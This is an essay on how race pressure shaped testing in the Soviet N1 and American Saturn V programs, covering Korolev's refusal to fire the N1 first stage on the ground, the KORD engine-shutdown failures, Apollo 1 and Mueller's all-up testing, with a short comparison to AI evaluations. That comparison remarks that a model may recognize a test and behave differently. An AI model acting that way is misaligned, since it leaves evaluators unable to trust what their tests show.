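# Race pressure and integrated testing: the N1, Saturn V, Apollo 1 and AI evaluation

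## Integrated testing and the race to the Moon

In the 1960s the Soviet Union and the United States raced to land people on the Moon, and each built a giant rocket to do it, the Soviet N1 and the American Saturn V. Both programs cut tests. Soviet engineers never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground before launching it. NASA flew the complete Saturn V on its first launch, although its rocket engineers were used to testing new vehicles step by step.

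The N1 flew four times without a crew between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. The Saturn V carried astronauts to the first Moon landing in July 1969. Earlier in Apollo, the American lunar program, a fire had killed three astronauts in their spacecraft on 27 January 1967, during a test of the complete vehicle on the launch pad.

It is hard to draw a simple rule from the two programs' records. Both dropped tests, but only the N1 program went on to lose its rockets. Apollo succeeded, but its worst accident happened during a test of the kind engineers run to make a flight safe. To understand these records, we need to look at what engineers can learn from each kind of test and what each program gave up.

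### Testing a part and testing the whole

A rocket stage is a section of the rocket with its own tanks and engines, which drops away once it has burned its propellant. Verifying a stage means showing, before use, that it does what it must and that nothing dangerous happens. The Saturn V's first stage is a good example because its builders tested it at many levels.

The stage had five F-1 engines. Running one F-1 by itself on a stand is a component test, because it tests a single part. An integrated test runs the complete system, or a complete stage of it, with all its parts working together. Many useful tests fall between these two kinds. *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980) describes several copies of the first stage that NASA never meant to fly. Engineers used one, which had no engines, to find out what loads the structure could bear. Another, also without engines, went to Florida so that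 launch crews could check their buildings and equipment against it.

A third copy was for static firing, which means running a stage's engines at full thrust while a stand holds the stage down. At the test site in Mississippi, four huge arms gripped the tail of the rocket, and up to 1.1 million liters of water a minute poured through the steel channel under the engines to keep it from melting. All five engines shared the same tanks and controls, so this was an integrated test of the stage. Each F-1 engine fired for an average of 650 seconds on the ground before a launch, compared with about 150 seconds in flight.

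A flight test launches the vehicle and adds things that no test stand can supply, such as acceleration, thinning air and the separation of one stage from the next. It is poorly suited to learning gradually. Test pilots can fly a new airplane for hundreds or thousands of hours before it enters service, but every part of a Saturn flew only once, as Bilstein points out. Engineers could not recover the rocket, inspect it and try again, so they had only the measurements it radioed back.

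### What only the whole can show

The N1 had 42 engines across its three stages, 30 of them in the first. *Rockets and People*, NASA's English edition of Boris Chertok's memoirs, describes how the number of engines frightened the reliability specialists. Chertok ran control systems for the N1's chief designer, Sergei Korolev. Even proven missiles failed because of their engines at least twice in 100 launches. If each of 42 engines fails that often, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁴², or about 57 percent, so the specialists expected at least one failure in every two launches.

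Chertok's team answered with KORD, a system that monitored the engines and shut down any that seemed about to fail. It also shut down the engine directly opposite, to keep the thrust balanced. The first stage had enough reserve thrust to lose four engines, or two pairs. By a rough calculation, this should have greatly reduced the risk from engine failures. If each of the 30 engines had a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 45 percent, but the chance of three or more, which is roughly where two pairs stop being enough, would be only about 2 percent.

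The arithmetic holds only if the engines fail independently. Spare parts give no protection against a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several parts at once. Testing engines one by one shows how often an engine fails, but very little about whether several will fail together.

On the N1's first flight, on 21 February 1969, a fault spread from one part of the rocket to another. Chertok, who led the inquiry into KORD's part in the loss, traces the fault in the NASA edition of his account. As the engines started, small explosive charges opened their propellant valves and sent a jolt of voltage through the cables. At engine 12 the jolt resembled the signal of a pump running out of control, so KORD shut the engine down a third of a second after liftoff. It also shut down engine 24, on the opposite side. Engine 12 had nothing wrong with it, but the cables in its part of the stage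 were the most prone to this interference.

The rocket could fly without those two engines. But about six seconds into the flight, vibration snapped a thin tube that led to a pressure sensor, and at 25 seconds a second tube broke. Gas at 340°C escaped from one and kerosene from the other, and at 55 seconds the mixture caught fire. The fire burned through the insulation on the cables. Power lines ran in the same bundles as KORD's sensor lines, so current leaked into the sensor lines, and KORD registered it as dangerous pulsation in every engine. At about 69 seconds it shut down all 28 that were still running.

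Vibration broke the plumbing, which caused a fire. The fire connected wires that should have stayed separate, and the wires carried a false command. Each of these parts might well have passed a test on its own. But a flight may not have been the only way to expose the problem. Chertok's team later reproduced the false signal at engine 12 on a ground rig with real cables and KORD instruments. The full electrical test rig had not been ready before the launch. Factories delivered instruments and cables for the flight rockets first and for the test rigs much later. Everyone thought this practice was wrong, but nobody could change it.

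People are also part of the system being tested. Before the first launch, Soviet crews spent several months using a full-scale model of the N1 to rehearse every step of launch preparation except firing the engines. The rehearsals exposed many faults in how the systems interacted, but Chertok thought their main result was getting people and systems to work together.

NASA had a similar experience with its countdown rehearsal for the first Saturn V in 1967. Bilstein reports that the rehearsal took three weeks instead of about one. Propellant valves on the first stage opened all at once instead of in sequence, moisture shorted cable connections on the third stage, and the crews grew tired. Saturn V program manager Arthur Rudolph was not surprised, since this was the first time that so many components had come together in one system. He concluded that future countdowns needed planned pauses to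 replace worn parts and let people rest.

### Four ways to cut a test

When people say that a program cut its testing, they may mean that it skipped a test, replaced it with another kind, shortened it or ran it badly. These are different failings, and people can easily blame one for harm that another caused.

The plainest case is a skipped test. The N1's first stage never had a static firing, although it had the most engines and had to work before anything else could. Soviet engineers did not generally skip such firings, even on the N1. According to Chertok's memoir (NASA), ground crews fired a full-scale second stage, with all eight engines, once and a full-scale third stage three times.

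Replacing a test means giving up one kind of evidence and relying on another. The N1's managers relied on flights to show what a first-stage firing would have shown. NASA, by contrast, gave up a series of partial flights and relied more on its ground tests. Bilstein estimates that the older step-by-step approach would have taken four flights and an extra 12 months of preparation. The quality of a replacement depends on which faults the new test can reveal and how much hardware it destroys in the process.

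A program can also keep a test but give it less time or hardware. Apollo's spacecraft came under this kind of pressure. NASA reviewers in the mid-1960s found that major ground testing was starting three to nine months late and that the program had eliminated seven articles originally due by the end of 1965. The program had also revised its schedule several times, so it absorbed some of the delay by postponing dates rather than reducing testing. By contrast, managers let the Saturn V countdown rehearsal run for three weeks instead of the planned one, despite their deadline.

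Running a test badly is a separate problem, because the program can still count the test as done. The Apollo 1 fire is the extreme case, since the test itself killed the crew. A test can also go wrong less visibly if nobody waits for its results. A main load-bearing part of the N1's first stage broke too early in ten strength tests before engineers got a satisfactory result. By then production had moved on, and the managers chose to fly the first one or two rockets gently, without all of the fixes.

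### The two rockets compared

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. The Soviet Union committed to one three years later, in a decree that Erickson's *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* dates to 3 August 1964. The decree called for flight tests in 1966 and a landing in 1967 or 1968, around the 50th anniversary of the Russian Revolution. That deadline had passed before the first N1 flew. The dates and failure times for the N1 below come from RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*.

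| | N1 | Saturn V |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Land one cosmonaut on the Moon before the Americans | Land astronauts on the Moon |
| Deadline | 1967–68 | End of 1969 |
| Height | 105 meters | 111 meters |
| First-stage engines | 30 | 5 |
| Thrust at liftoff | 4,500 tons | About 3,400 tons |
| Payload to low Earth orbit | 95 tons | 130 tons |
| First flight | 21 February 1969 | 9 November 1967 |
| Outcome | Four failures: at 69 seconds, at liftoff, at 50 seconds and at 107 seconds; cancellation in May 1974 | Moon landing on 20 July 1969; no rocket lost |

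The N1 produced more thrust than the Saturn V but could carry less payload. It needed 30 engines because Soviet industry had not mastered very large ones. Its upper stages burned kerosene, while the Saturn V's burned liquid hydrogen, which gives more thrust for its weight.

The Saturn record is slightly worse than it looks. The foreword to Bilstein's history, by the director of the NASA center that developed the rockets, counts 32 launches of the three Saturn types without a failure. But on the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, igniter lines in an upper-stage engine failed, and NASA had to modify them. That launch was a success only in the sense that the rocket did not crash. The Saturn record is still far better than that of the N1, which was lost on all four of its launches.

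### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether test flights can replace ground tests. Chertok came to think that they could not, and called the loss of the first N1 the logical result of saving money on a ground stand. Erickson agrees, and regards the Soviet reliance on repeated test flights as an outdated method inherited from the artillery. He considers Apollo's ground testing more methodical and cheaper. But flights can reveal things that ground tests cannot, and NASA itself took a large gamble on a first flight. The harder problem is deciding which faults a program can risk discovering in flight.

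Even those who want more ground tests have to account for Apollo 1, which showed that a program can run the right test at the right time and still lose its crew. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of safety. Safety also depends on how people set up each test, what hazards they notice, and whether anyone has the authority to stop it.

Race pressure, the pressure to finish before a rival, is easy to confuse with a shortage of money or a deadline that a program sets for itself. Both programs faced all three. Korolev told Chertok that the Soviet side was poorer than the American one, and Erickson puts much of the blame on scarce funding, feuding designers and a political system that could not coordinate them. If those were the causes, the N1 program might still have gone without its test stand even with no American rival. But slowing the race should have protected the tests if the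 race was the cause.

The same distinction matters for companies that develop AI models, which also decide how much to test while rivals are close behind. Their tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision about its use. The comparison with rockets is inexact. A company can copy a model and run the same evaluation thousands of times, and a failure does not damage a launch site. But people usually use a model with filters, monitoring and other software, so evaluating the model alone may be closer to firing a single engine than to firing the whole stage. Unlike a rocket engine, a model may also recognize a test and behave differently because of it.

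## Korolev's decision not to fire the N1 first stage on the ground

Leonid Voskresenskiy, a deputy Korolev prized as a tester, wanted a ground stand that could hold down the N1's complete first stage while all its engines ran. Korolev refused, and in mid-December 1964 he explained why to Boris Chertok.

The explanation comes from Chertok's memoir, which NASA published in English. Chertok says he reconstructed the conversation from memory decades later. His own system, KORD, shut down the engines on the first flight, so he also had an interest in spreading the responsibility by blaming the missing test stand. But he does not hide KORD's errors, and he presents a serious case for Korolev's decision.

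### The argument in December 1964

Voskresenskiy, working with a design institute and the rocket-testing institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, had roughly estimated that the stand would cost a hundred million, presumably rubles, and take at least three to four years. Design and coordination alone would take the first year, so nobody could fire the stage before 1968. It was also unclear where to put the stand. Builders at Tyuratam, the launch site in Kazakhstan, had barely started on the N1's assembly hall and launch pads.

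Voskresenskiy took the refusal personally. He had recently recovered from a heart attack, and on an evening walk with Chertok and another deputy, Konstantin Bushuyev, he talked about nothing else. He was surprised that the other deputies had not backed him. He told them that if the decision went against the stand, he would still go fishing and mushroom hunting with them but would not work on the N1. He also opposed Korolev's test program publicly, which damaged their close friendship, but Korolev did not give way. By the time the N1 flew, another deputy, Yevgeniy Shabarov, was in charge of flight-testing new vehicles, and Shabarov's main aide, Boris Dorofeyev, reported on the N1's tests.

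Chertok also tried to persuade Korolev in the December conversation, starting with KORD, the engine-monitoring system. The N1's engines were still so unreliable that his team struggled to find any steady reading for judging their condition. KORD also had to be far more reliable than any single engine, because it would monitor 30 of them on the first stage. Chertok told Korolev that firing the fully assembled stage would be a better way to check all this.

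Korolev did not dispute the benefits of firing the first stage on the ground, but he said his deputies had no right to raise the question if they wanted the N1 to exist at all. They wanted stands, experiments and reliability, "but I, Korolev, don't allow you this!" As a partial substitute, he proposed firing the second and third stages at Zagorsk, which was getting the equipment to build them and could test them on its existing stands after some modification. He considered a stand for the first stage unrealistic.

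According to Chertok, Korolev argued that asking for a ground firing of the first stage would end the program, but never that the stage would be safe without one.

### Why Korolev thought he could not ask

Party and government decrees set the N1's dates. Flight tests were due to begin in 1965 until a decree of 19 June 1964 moved them to 1966. Chertok writes that everyone involved knew one extra year would not be enough and that a sensible delay would have been at least three. But nobody dared to propose that to the Politburo, the top body of the Communist Party. Mikhail Ryazanskiy, who designed the radio systems, compared the decree to docking a terrier's tail a little at a time so that it would hurt less. Requesting a test stand that could not operate before 1968 would have meant admitting to the leadership that its dates could not be met.

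Korolev had also committed himself to an early landing. *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA, quotes a 1965 letter in which he said he and his colleagues were extremely alarmed by American progress and proposed a Soviet landing in 1968. On that schedule, cosmonauts would have landed in the same year that the stand first became available.

The budget left just as little room for a test stand. The cost estimates given to the party leadership were too low, and the officials who handled them knew it. They warned the designers not to frighten the Politburo with requests for many billions of rubles. Two rival designers, Vladimir Chelomey and Mikhail Yangel, had their own heavy rockets to offer and would have argued that theirs were cheaper. Georgiy Pashkov, an official with long experience of Soviet planning, suggested that Korolev start building at least four rockets a year, draw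 in every factory he needed and then come back for another decree, since hardly anyone would shut down a project of that size. A test stand did not suit this strategy, because it would cost a great deal early on without adding any rockets to the production line.

In 1962 the designers expected the N1 to lift 75 tons into orbit and planned to launch three rockets and assemble the lunar ship in space. Korolev gave up that plan, partly because critics would call it complicated and unreliable compared with the American single launch. But 75 tons was too little for a landing with one rocket, and Soviet industry had no hydrogen engines to make the upper stages more efficient. So the designers added six engines to the 24 already on the first stage. These added 900 tons of thrust and, with other changes, were expected to raise the payload to about 93 tons.

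Even the redesigned N1 could barely land one cosmonaut. Korolev opened the December conversation by demanding that Chertok "give back" 800 kilograms, although Chertok's systems were already more than 500 kilograms over their limit. Adding six engines also required changes to the first stage's plumbing, wiring, tanks and heat shield, and the factory already had parts made to the old drawings. The redesign gave engineers more reason to test the complete stage, which would have a quarter more engines and a new layout. But it was a bad time to order a test stand, because they had not settled what the stand would have to hold.

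Yuriy Mozzhorin, who directed the Soviet space industry's leading research institute, told Chertok in 1996 that the memoir unfairly made it look as if the deputies had understood the N1's flaws while Korolev stubbornly ignored them. Mozzhorin had studied the lunar program at the request of Dmitriy Ustinov, one of the most powerful officials in the defense industry, and believed that Korolev may have understood the situation better than any of them. In Mozzhorin's view, the demand for 800 kilograms was a test of loyalty, and Korolev needed a very large rocket as soon as possible. If the single-launch landing failed, engineers would at least have tried out the rocket, and Korolev could return with sounder plans for the Moon and Mars.

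Mozzhorin's defense explains why Korolev would promise a landing he may have doubted, but it does less to excuse the lack of a test stand for the first stage. If the rocket mattered more than the landing, the first stage mattered most, since every later plan for the Moon or Mars depended on it.

### What took the place of the firing

The engines came from Nikolay Kuznetsov's bureau in Kuybyshev, which made aircraft engines and had begun work on rocket engines only in 1959. Its engineers first fired the NK-15, the N1's first-stage engine, on 15 November 1963, according to *Космические двигатели СНТК имени Н.Д. Кузнецова* (Тресвятский, Федорченко and Данильченко, 2006), a history written inside the bureau's successor company. They ran into violent pressure oscillations in the combustion chamber, pressure surges at startup, and pumps and turbines that broke up and burned. False alarms made KORD,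 the engine monitoring system, less effective. When Korolev turned down the test stand, the NK-15 had been firing for only 13 months, and he knew about its troubles.

The bureau went on to test components extensively, and the NK-15 passed its official bench trials in 1967. *Modification and Verification Testing of a Russian NK-33 Rocket Engine* (Hulka, Forde and colleagues, 1998), written by engineers from the American company Aerojet and from Kuznetsov's company, reports nearly 90,000 seconds of firing on nearly 600 engines before the N1 first flew. In the Russian magazine Двигатель (1999), the heads of Kuznetsov's company put the total above 100,000 seconds. By the lower count, each engine ran for an average of about 150 seconds, compared with the roughly 120 seconds it had to work in flight. These firings are good evidence about the NK-15 as a design, but much weaker evidence about the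 particular engines on a particular rocket.

Kuznetsov's bureau could not test-fire each of those engines before flight because it had developed the NK-15 for a single use. Explosive charges opened its propellant valves, for example. The bureau instead fired a sample of the engines it produced and accepted the others based on the results. Тресвятский and colleagues do not describe the NK-15's acceptance scheme directly, but they report that its successor, the NK-33, went through acceptance firings as well as sampling. They say this was possible because the NK-33 could start repeatedly without being rebuilt after each run. This implies that the NK-15 had only sampling.

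Testing a sample of engines from each batch works well for finding a fault the whole batch shares, such as one caused by a bad casting method, but it can easily miss a crack or a loose fragment in one engine. The 30 first-stage engines on the first N1 had very likely never been fired before launch, whereas each F-1 engine on a Saturn V had already run for several minutes on the ground.

The single-use engine also limited what Voskresenskiy's stand could have done. Engineers could not have fired a first stage and then flown it with the same engines, so they would have had to build a stage only for testing and use up 30 engines on it. Such a firing could have exposed design flaws, including faults that spread from one engine to another, but it could not have cleared the individual engines on the next rocket. That required an engine that could run more than once, and the bureau started work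 on one, the NK-33, only in 1968. According to Hulka and colleagues, the bureau wanted to make acceptance tests and stage tests possible. The NK-33 passed its certification tests in 1971–72, but the government ended the lunar program before the engine could fly on an N1.

Korolev's own proposal, to fire the upper stages at Zagorsk, went ahead. Vick, Berman and colleagues, in *Zagorski Primary Static Test Stand (closeup)*, say the stand had earlier been used for the rockets for Sputnik, Vostok and Soyuz. Zak adds that engineers used it for the N1's second, third and fourth stages. The most relevant test was the second-stage firing on 23 June 1968, with eight engines that were nearly the same type as those on the first stage and together produced 1,200 tons of thrust.

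This integrated test could show whether eight engines would run properly from shared tanks. But the first stage had almost four times as much thrust, with 24 engines in an outer ring and six in an inner one. Its cables were also laid out differently, so the test was unlikely to expose the weak spot in the wiring near engine 12. The test also came late, after workers had finished assembling the first flight rocket at the beginning of 1968 and had taken it out to the pad in May.

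### How KORD was supposed to contain a failure

KORD was meant to deal with engine failures that testing had not prevented. Sensors on each engine measured the pressure in the combustion chamber, pump speed, and the temperature and pressure pulsations in the gas generator, a small burner that drives the pumps. Kuznetsov's engineers set the emergency limit for each reading. When a reading crossed its limit, KORD signaled the rocket's control system to shut down that engine and its partner.

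This pairing mattered because the N1's main engines did not swivel, and the rocket steered by running engines on one side of the outer ring harder than those on the other. Losing a single engine would therefore have pushed it off course.

Chertok told Korolev that KORD and the control system needed four or five hundredths of a second to stop an engine, so they could do nothing about one that was going to explode within thousandths of a second. The scheme therefore assumed that engines would fail fairly slowly and with warning signs that the designers already knew, but in 1964 Chertok's team was still looking for those signs.

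The opposite danger was that KORD would shut down good engines by mistake. Nikolay Pilyugin, whose institute built the N1's control system, refused to develop KORD because he did not want to answer for dozens of such shutdowns. Korolev then told Chertok to find another reliable contractor or do the work himself. Chertok asked his colleagues, found nobody else willing to take it on, and kept it. He thought designers of emergency systems took all the blame for mistaken activations but got no thanks when the systems worked.

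KORD was thus a weak substitute for a first-stage firing, because it also needed to be tested in one. Engineers could feed it artificial signals in a laboratory, but they could not reproduce the heat, vibration and electrical noise of 30 engines running side by side, the conditions in which KORD had to tell a failing engine from a healthy one.

### The state of testing in February 1969

Korolev died in 1966. Vasiliy Mishin, who had actively supported his opposition to the test stand, succeeded him as chief designer. Mishin was still in charge on 9 February 1969, when a state commission met at Tyuratam to decide whether the first N1 was ready. Each chief designer reported on his own system. The table shows how far testing had come. Most of it follows Chertok, and the entry on vibration comes from FAS's *The First Photograph of SL-X-15/N1-L3*.

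| Part of the rocket | State before the first launch |
|---|---|
| First stage | No firing of the complete stage |
| Second stage | One firing of a full-scale unit; the flight engines lacked their high-altitude nozzles |
| Third stage | Three firings of a full-scale unit |
| Vibration | Tests of each stage separately; the complete rocket only as a quarter-scale model |
| Electrical systems | Full test rig not ready |
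| Flight computer | Too many errors to fly; an analog system in its place |
| Launch preparation | Several months of rehearsal with a full-scale model |

FAS also quotes Mishin as saying that nobody ever equipped the launch pads to hold the first stage down for a firing. The pads therefore offered no cheaper way to run the test Voskresenskiy had wanted.

Without the electrical rig, engineers ran the tests on the flight rocket. They took it to the pad, ran the electrical checks and a simulated launch with the ground equipment, and hauled it back to the assembly building for more testing and modifications. This let them check the real connections between rocket and pad. But it tied up the flight rocket, and they could hardly provoke dangerous faults in it as they could have on a rig.

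The commission also had a forecast of the rocket's chances. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*, Mozzhorin's institute based it on the failure records of 30 Soviet missiles and launch vehicles. The institute first put the chance of the mission completing all its tasks, which included sending an uncrewed spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and back, at just over 1 percent. The most optimistic assumptions raised this to 16 percent.

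Mozzhorin thought presenting such numbers would be political suicide. He ordered a new calculation that left out failures due to poor quality control or operating errors and counted only those with previously unknown causes. This gave 67 percent, with a range from 38 to 90. The omission mattered because poor workmanship is one of the main things engineers look for when they fire an engine or a stage before flight, and the N1's first-stage engines had not had that check.

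Even the improved figure met with silence. Pilyugin said nobody had the right to certify a rocket with such a high chance of failure. He then proposed ignoring the historical record and relying on personal assurances from the head of each system, and most of the commission agreed.

General Aleksandr Kurushin, who commanded the launch range, objected to the launch, saying that both the rocket and the ground equipment had numerous unresolved faults. Sergey Afanasyev, the minister chairing the meeting, called a break, during which he and Mishin lobbied Kurushin's superior, Marshal Nikolay Krylov. Krylov gave in on the condition that engineers fix all the faults before launch, and Kurushin withdrew his objection.

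Kurushin had good grounds for concern. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the final integrated tests in the assembly building had apparently revealed many problems, and the launch certificate did not require the signatures of the officers who ran those tests. More faults appeared as soon as the crews switched the rocket on at the pad. The crews worked on these faults in the open, dozens of meters above the ground, at −30°C. The N1 lifted off 12 days after the meeting.

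### Whether the argument held on what people knew in 1964

Korolev had good reason to fear for the program. In the spring of 1964 he told Chertok that the Ministry of Defense had almost stopped paying for construction at the launch site. Nikita Khrushchev had promised to find whatever resources the lunar landing needed, but his colleagues removed him from power that October. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences and head of the expert commission on the N1, doubted that the design could land even one man. Asking for a hundred million then might well have given the N1's rivals a chance, although the sum was small beside the many billions the program would really cost.

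But Korolev had helped create the schedule that left no time for the stand. In 1963 Valeriy Kalmykov, the minister responsible for radio electronics, asked Chertok whether the designers really meant to prepare a landing in three years, when he thought they needed six or seven. Chertok admitted he was not certain the date was realistic, but said a later one might let the project drag on indefinitely. Kalmykov then wrote to the party leadership to propose a delay, and Korolev sent an angry letter to stop him. Korolev may have been right to be suspicious, since Kalmykov's factories were overloaded with military orders and would have benefited from a postponement. Still, the longer timetable Kalmykov proposed was realistic and would have left time for the stand.

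The objection that a test stand would take too long depended on launch dates that the engineers did not believe. A stand ready in 1968 would be too late for a first flight in 1966, but hardly anyone expected the N1 to fly that early. During 1965 Chertok and Pilyugin's staff agreed off the record that they might manage a first launch in 1968 if the engines were ready. That December Chertok told Keldysh's commission that tests of the lunar spacecraft could not begin before 1968. The meeting grew noisy, and Keldysh moved on to the next speaker without questioning Chertok.

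Construction was a better reason to refuse a test stand. The N1's first stage was too large to transport in one piece, so workers had to weld and assemble it at Tyuratam. A stand anywhere else would have needed its own assembly plant, and a stand at Tyuratam would have taken builders from the launch pads, which were already behind schedule. In NASA's edition, Chertok names the completion and acceptance of the launch site as the main cause of the delay to the first flight, ahead of the structural repairs. Building a huge test stand as well might have delayed the flight further.

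Korolev had no real answer to Chertok's technical point that firing the upper stages could not show how 30 engines and KORD would behave together. He knew in 1964 that the engines were immature, that a new bureau was building them and that KORD was unproven. His argument was reasonable as a judgment of what he could safely ask for, but it gave no reason to expect the first stage to work.

The official schedule then kept the decision from being reconsidered. A decree of February 1967 called for the first launch in the third quarter of that year, a date nobody considered realistic even when the leadership signed the decree. Each new launch date was only a year or two away, so a stand that took three or four years to build always seemed certain to be finished too late. In fact, more than four years passed between Korolev's refusal and the first launch, which was enough time to build one.

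## Mueller's case for flying the complete Saturn V first

NASA also gave up tests that its rocket engineers wanted, though these were test flights rather than ground firings. The engineers worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 missile in wartime Germany. In the fall of 1963, George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight program, asked them to launch the Saturn V with every stage live from the first test flight, an approach called all-up testing.

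### One major change per flight

Huntsville's own practice was step-by-step flight testing, flying one new live stage at a time with dummy stages above it. It had begun testing its first large rocket, the Saturn I, this way. American Spacecraft's *Appendix C* lists a dummy second stage on the first flight, in October 1961, and another on the second flight, which carried 95 tons of water.

Von Braun writes in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that his engineers had learned "the hard way" that making more than one major change between flights never seemed to work out. They had fired dozens of V-2s before the missile was ready for use, and many of them remembered the repeated early failures of the later Redstone and Jupiter missiles.

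The rule makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If a rocket explodes and only one major part is new, engineers know where to look first. If three stages are new, they have many more possible causes to check, with only the radioed measurements as evidence. Dummy stages also limit the loss, because a faulty first stage then destroys tanks of water instead of expensive upper stages and a spacecraft.

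Von Braun recalled that NASA had expected to need about 20 Saturn Vs. At least ten would fly without a crew before anyone dared to put astronauts on board. The Redstone, Atlas and Titan missiles had made more uncrewed flights than that before they carried people. After the uncrewed Saturn V flights, crews would start in low Earth orbit and work their way toward the Moon, perhaps landing on the seventeenth flight, which would leave three rockets in reserve. These figures may be rough, because he also dates Mueller's proposal to 1964, although he had answered it in November 1963.

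### The memo of 31 October 1963

Mueller arrived at NASA on 3 September 1963 from Space Technology Laboratories, a company that helped the Air Force engineer its missiles. Eight weeks later he wrote to the directors of the three NASA centers that worked on Apollo. The memo, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), opens with the schedule and budget reviews that had led NASA to cancel the crewed Saturn I flights and rearrange the rest. It then discusses how NASA should test its rockets.

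Mueller wanted the first Saturn V to fly with all its stages live and a complete spacecraft on top. The first two flights would also test whether the spacecraft could re-enter the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon. He considered two successful flights enough before a crew flew, but the official schedule put the first crew on the seventh Saturn V.

The table compares the memo with the earlier plans. The dates of the earlier flights come from Bilstein, who describes a schedule issued by Mueller's predecessor, Brainerd Holmes. The number of uncrewed flights comes from von Braun.

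| | Earlier plans | Mueller's memo |
|---|---|---|
| First Saturn V flight | March 1966, with only the first stage live | January 1967, with all stages live and a complete spacecraft |
| Second flight | July 1966, with two live stages | April 1967, with all stages live and a complete spacecraft |
| Uncrewed flights before a crew | At least ten | At least two; six on the official schedule |

Bilstein says Mueller wanted a crew on the third flight, but the memo only allows for one that early. It keeps four more uncrewed flights on the schedule, which NASA could drop if the first two flights went well.

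Mueller also delayed the first flight by ten months. A rocket with dummy upper stages can fly as soon as its first stage is ready, but an all-up flight has to wait until every part is ready. The delay gave engineers more time to test the other stages on the ground, but trouble with one stage could now hold up the whole program.

*Interview Transcript* (Mueller, 1998), a NASA oral history, records Mueller saying that the decision had been easy because anyone who looked at Huntsville's test program could see that it would not put people on the Moon before the end of the decade. Whether he was right depends on how often NASA could launch. Holmes's first two flights were four months apart, and at that rate the seventeenth would have come in July 1971. At one launch every two months, the rate Mueller planned for later flights, it would have come in November 1968. But that date assumes an on-time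 start and no failures, and the rockets were already running late.

The other pressure was the budget. Bilstein writes that an influential senator threatened to vote against President Johnson's tax bill unless NASA's spending stayed below $5 billion. The threat may explain why NASA's leaders stuck with the plan, but it cannot have prompted Mueller's memo, which he wrote three weeks before Johnson became president. James Webb, who ran NASA, later described all-up testing as a very bold move that the agency made under this financial pressure.

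The memo does not mention the Soviet Union.

### Why a partial rocket is a poor test

The deadline can explain why Mueller wanted fewer flights, but he also had technical arguments that fewer would be enough. Von Braun came to regard his reasoning as "impeccable".

To test a first stage by itself, engineers have to replace the missing stages with something of equal weight. Water could supply the weight, but the Saturn V's upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which takes up about 14 times as much room as the same weight of water. As von Braun explains, a rocket carrying water would therefore be much shorter than the real one. It would bend and vibrate differently, and air would flow around it differently, so a successful flight would be weaker evidence that the full-length rocket could hold together and steer.

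Engineers could avoid this by building full-size dummy stages and filling them with liquid hydrogen, but then, von Braun writes, they might as well burn it. The more realistic a dummy stage is, the less it saves. Partial flights would still have had some value, since even a short rocket would have shown whether five F-1 engines worked together in flight.

Mueller also wanted to avoid what he called "dead-end" testing, which uses hardware that could not fly on a real mission without major changes. Von Braun's deputy, Eberhard Rees, pointed out that crews would have had to rearrange the launch site for each intermediate version of the rocket. Mueller argued that after all the work of preparing a single stage for flight, engineers would still have to prepare the whole rocket.

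His last argument was that a rocket could fail at any stage, so NASA might as well fly as far as it could and find out where the problems were. A flight with only one live stage can't test the other two. If, for illustration, each of three stages had an 80 percent chance of working, the complete rocket would have only a 51 percent chance of success, but it would have an 80 percent chance of reaching the point where the second stage starts and a 64 percent chance of reaching the third.

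This calculation leaves out the consequences of failure. Bilstein puts the cost of the first Saturn V at $135 million and its spacecraft at $45 million, so an explosion soon after liftoff would have destroyed $180 million of hardware. NASA would also have had to wait for another complete rocket and spacecraft. The calculation also assumes that engineers can tell afterward what went wrong.

They had a better chance of doing so than the V-2's builders had. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*, engineers planned 4,098 measurements during the first Saturn V flight, about two-thirds of them on the rocket. The stages also fire one after another, so engineers can use the time of a failure to narrow down where it began. Timing helps less when a fault in one stage causes damage later in another.

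### How Mueller persuaded Huntsville

Von Braun discussed the proposal with his senior staff over lunch on 4 November 1963. Bob Young, who ran the center's industrial operations, recalled "shock and incredulity", and Frank Williams, another participant, could not remember anyone who thought it was a good idea. Walter Haeussermann asked how anyone could estimate the chance that a first stage would work on its first flight. Others worried about the second stage, with its five liquid-hydrogen engines, and about whether the guidance equipment would be ready.

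The Air Force had already adopted all-up testing, a precedent Mueller could point to. Bilstein traces the practice to the Titan II missile and then to the Minuteman. Mueller had worked on both the Titan and Minuteman programs. The Minuteman's record was mixed, since the first attempt to launch one from an underground silo, in August 1961, ended in an explosion.

Arthur Rudolph, the Saturn V's program manager, thought the Minuteman was a poor comparison. It burned solid propellant, so it had none of the pumps and supercold tanks that made the Saturn V so complicated. During a visit to Huntsville in December, Mueller replied "So what?" when Rudolph showed him models of the two rockets built to the same scale.

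Rudolph had a point. The Titan II did burn liquid propellants, but it had only two stages and used no liquid hydrogen. The Air Force could also accept losing a few test missiles, because it planned to build hundreds. Its experience showed that all-up testing was possible, but not how likely a Saturn V was to survive its first flight.

The Los Angeles Times' *George Mueller dies at 97* quotes Ernst Stuhlinger, another of von Braun's rocket scientists, as saying that Mueller convinced them "not with a technical argument but with a psychological argument". Mueller told them they were the best team in the world and could do it.

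Stuhlinger's memory can be reconciled with von Braun's. The technical arguments were good reasons to think that partial flights would teach less than Huntsville expected, but they did not address how likely the complete rocket was to work. Flattery may have helped persuade Huntsville on that point. Dieter Grau, also at Huntsville, later wrote that Mueller could not guarantee success and his opponents could not guarantee failure.

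Huntsville's record gave some grounds for confidence. The first four Saturn I flights had all succeeded, although NASA had publicly predicted that half of the program's ten flights would fail. American Spacecraft cites these successes as part of the basis for the all-up decision. But these flights tested the rocket step by step, with no live upper stages, so they were better evidence for Huntsville's engineering than for Mueller's method.

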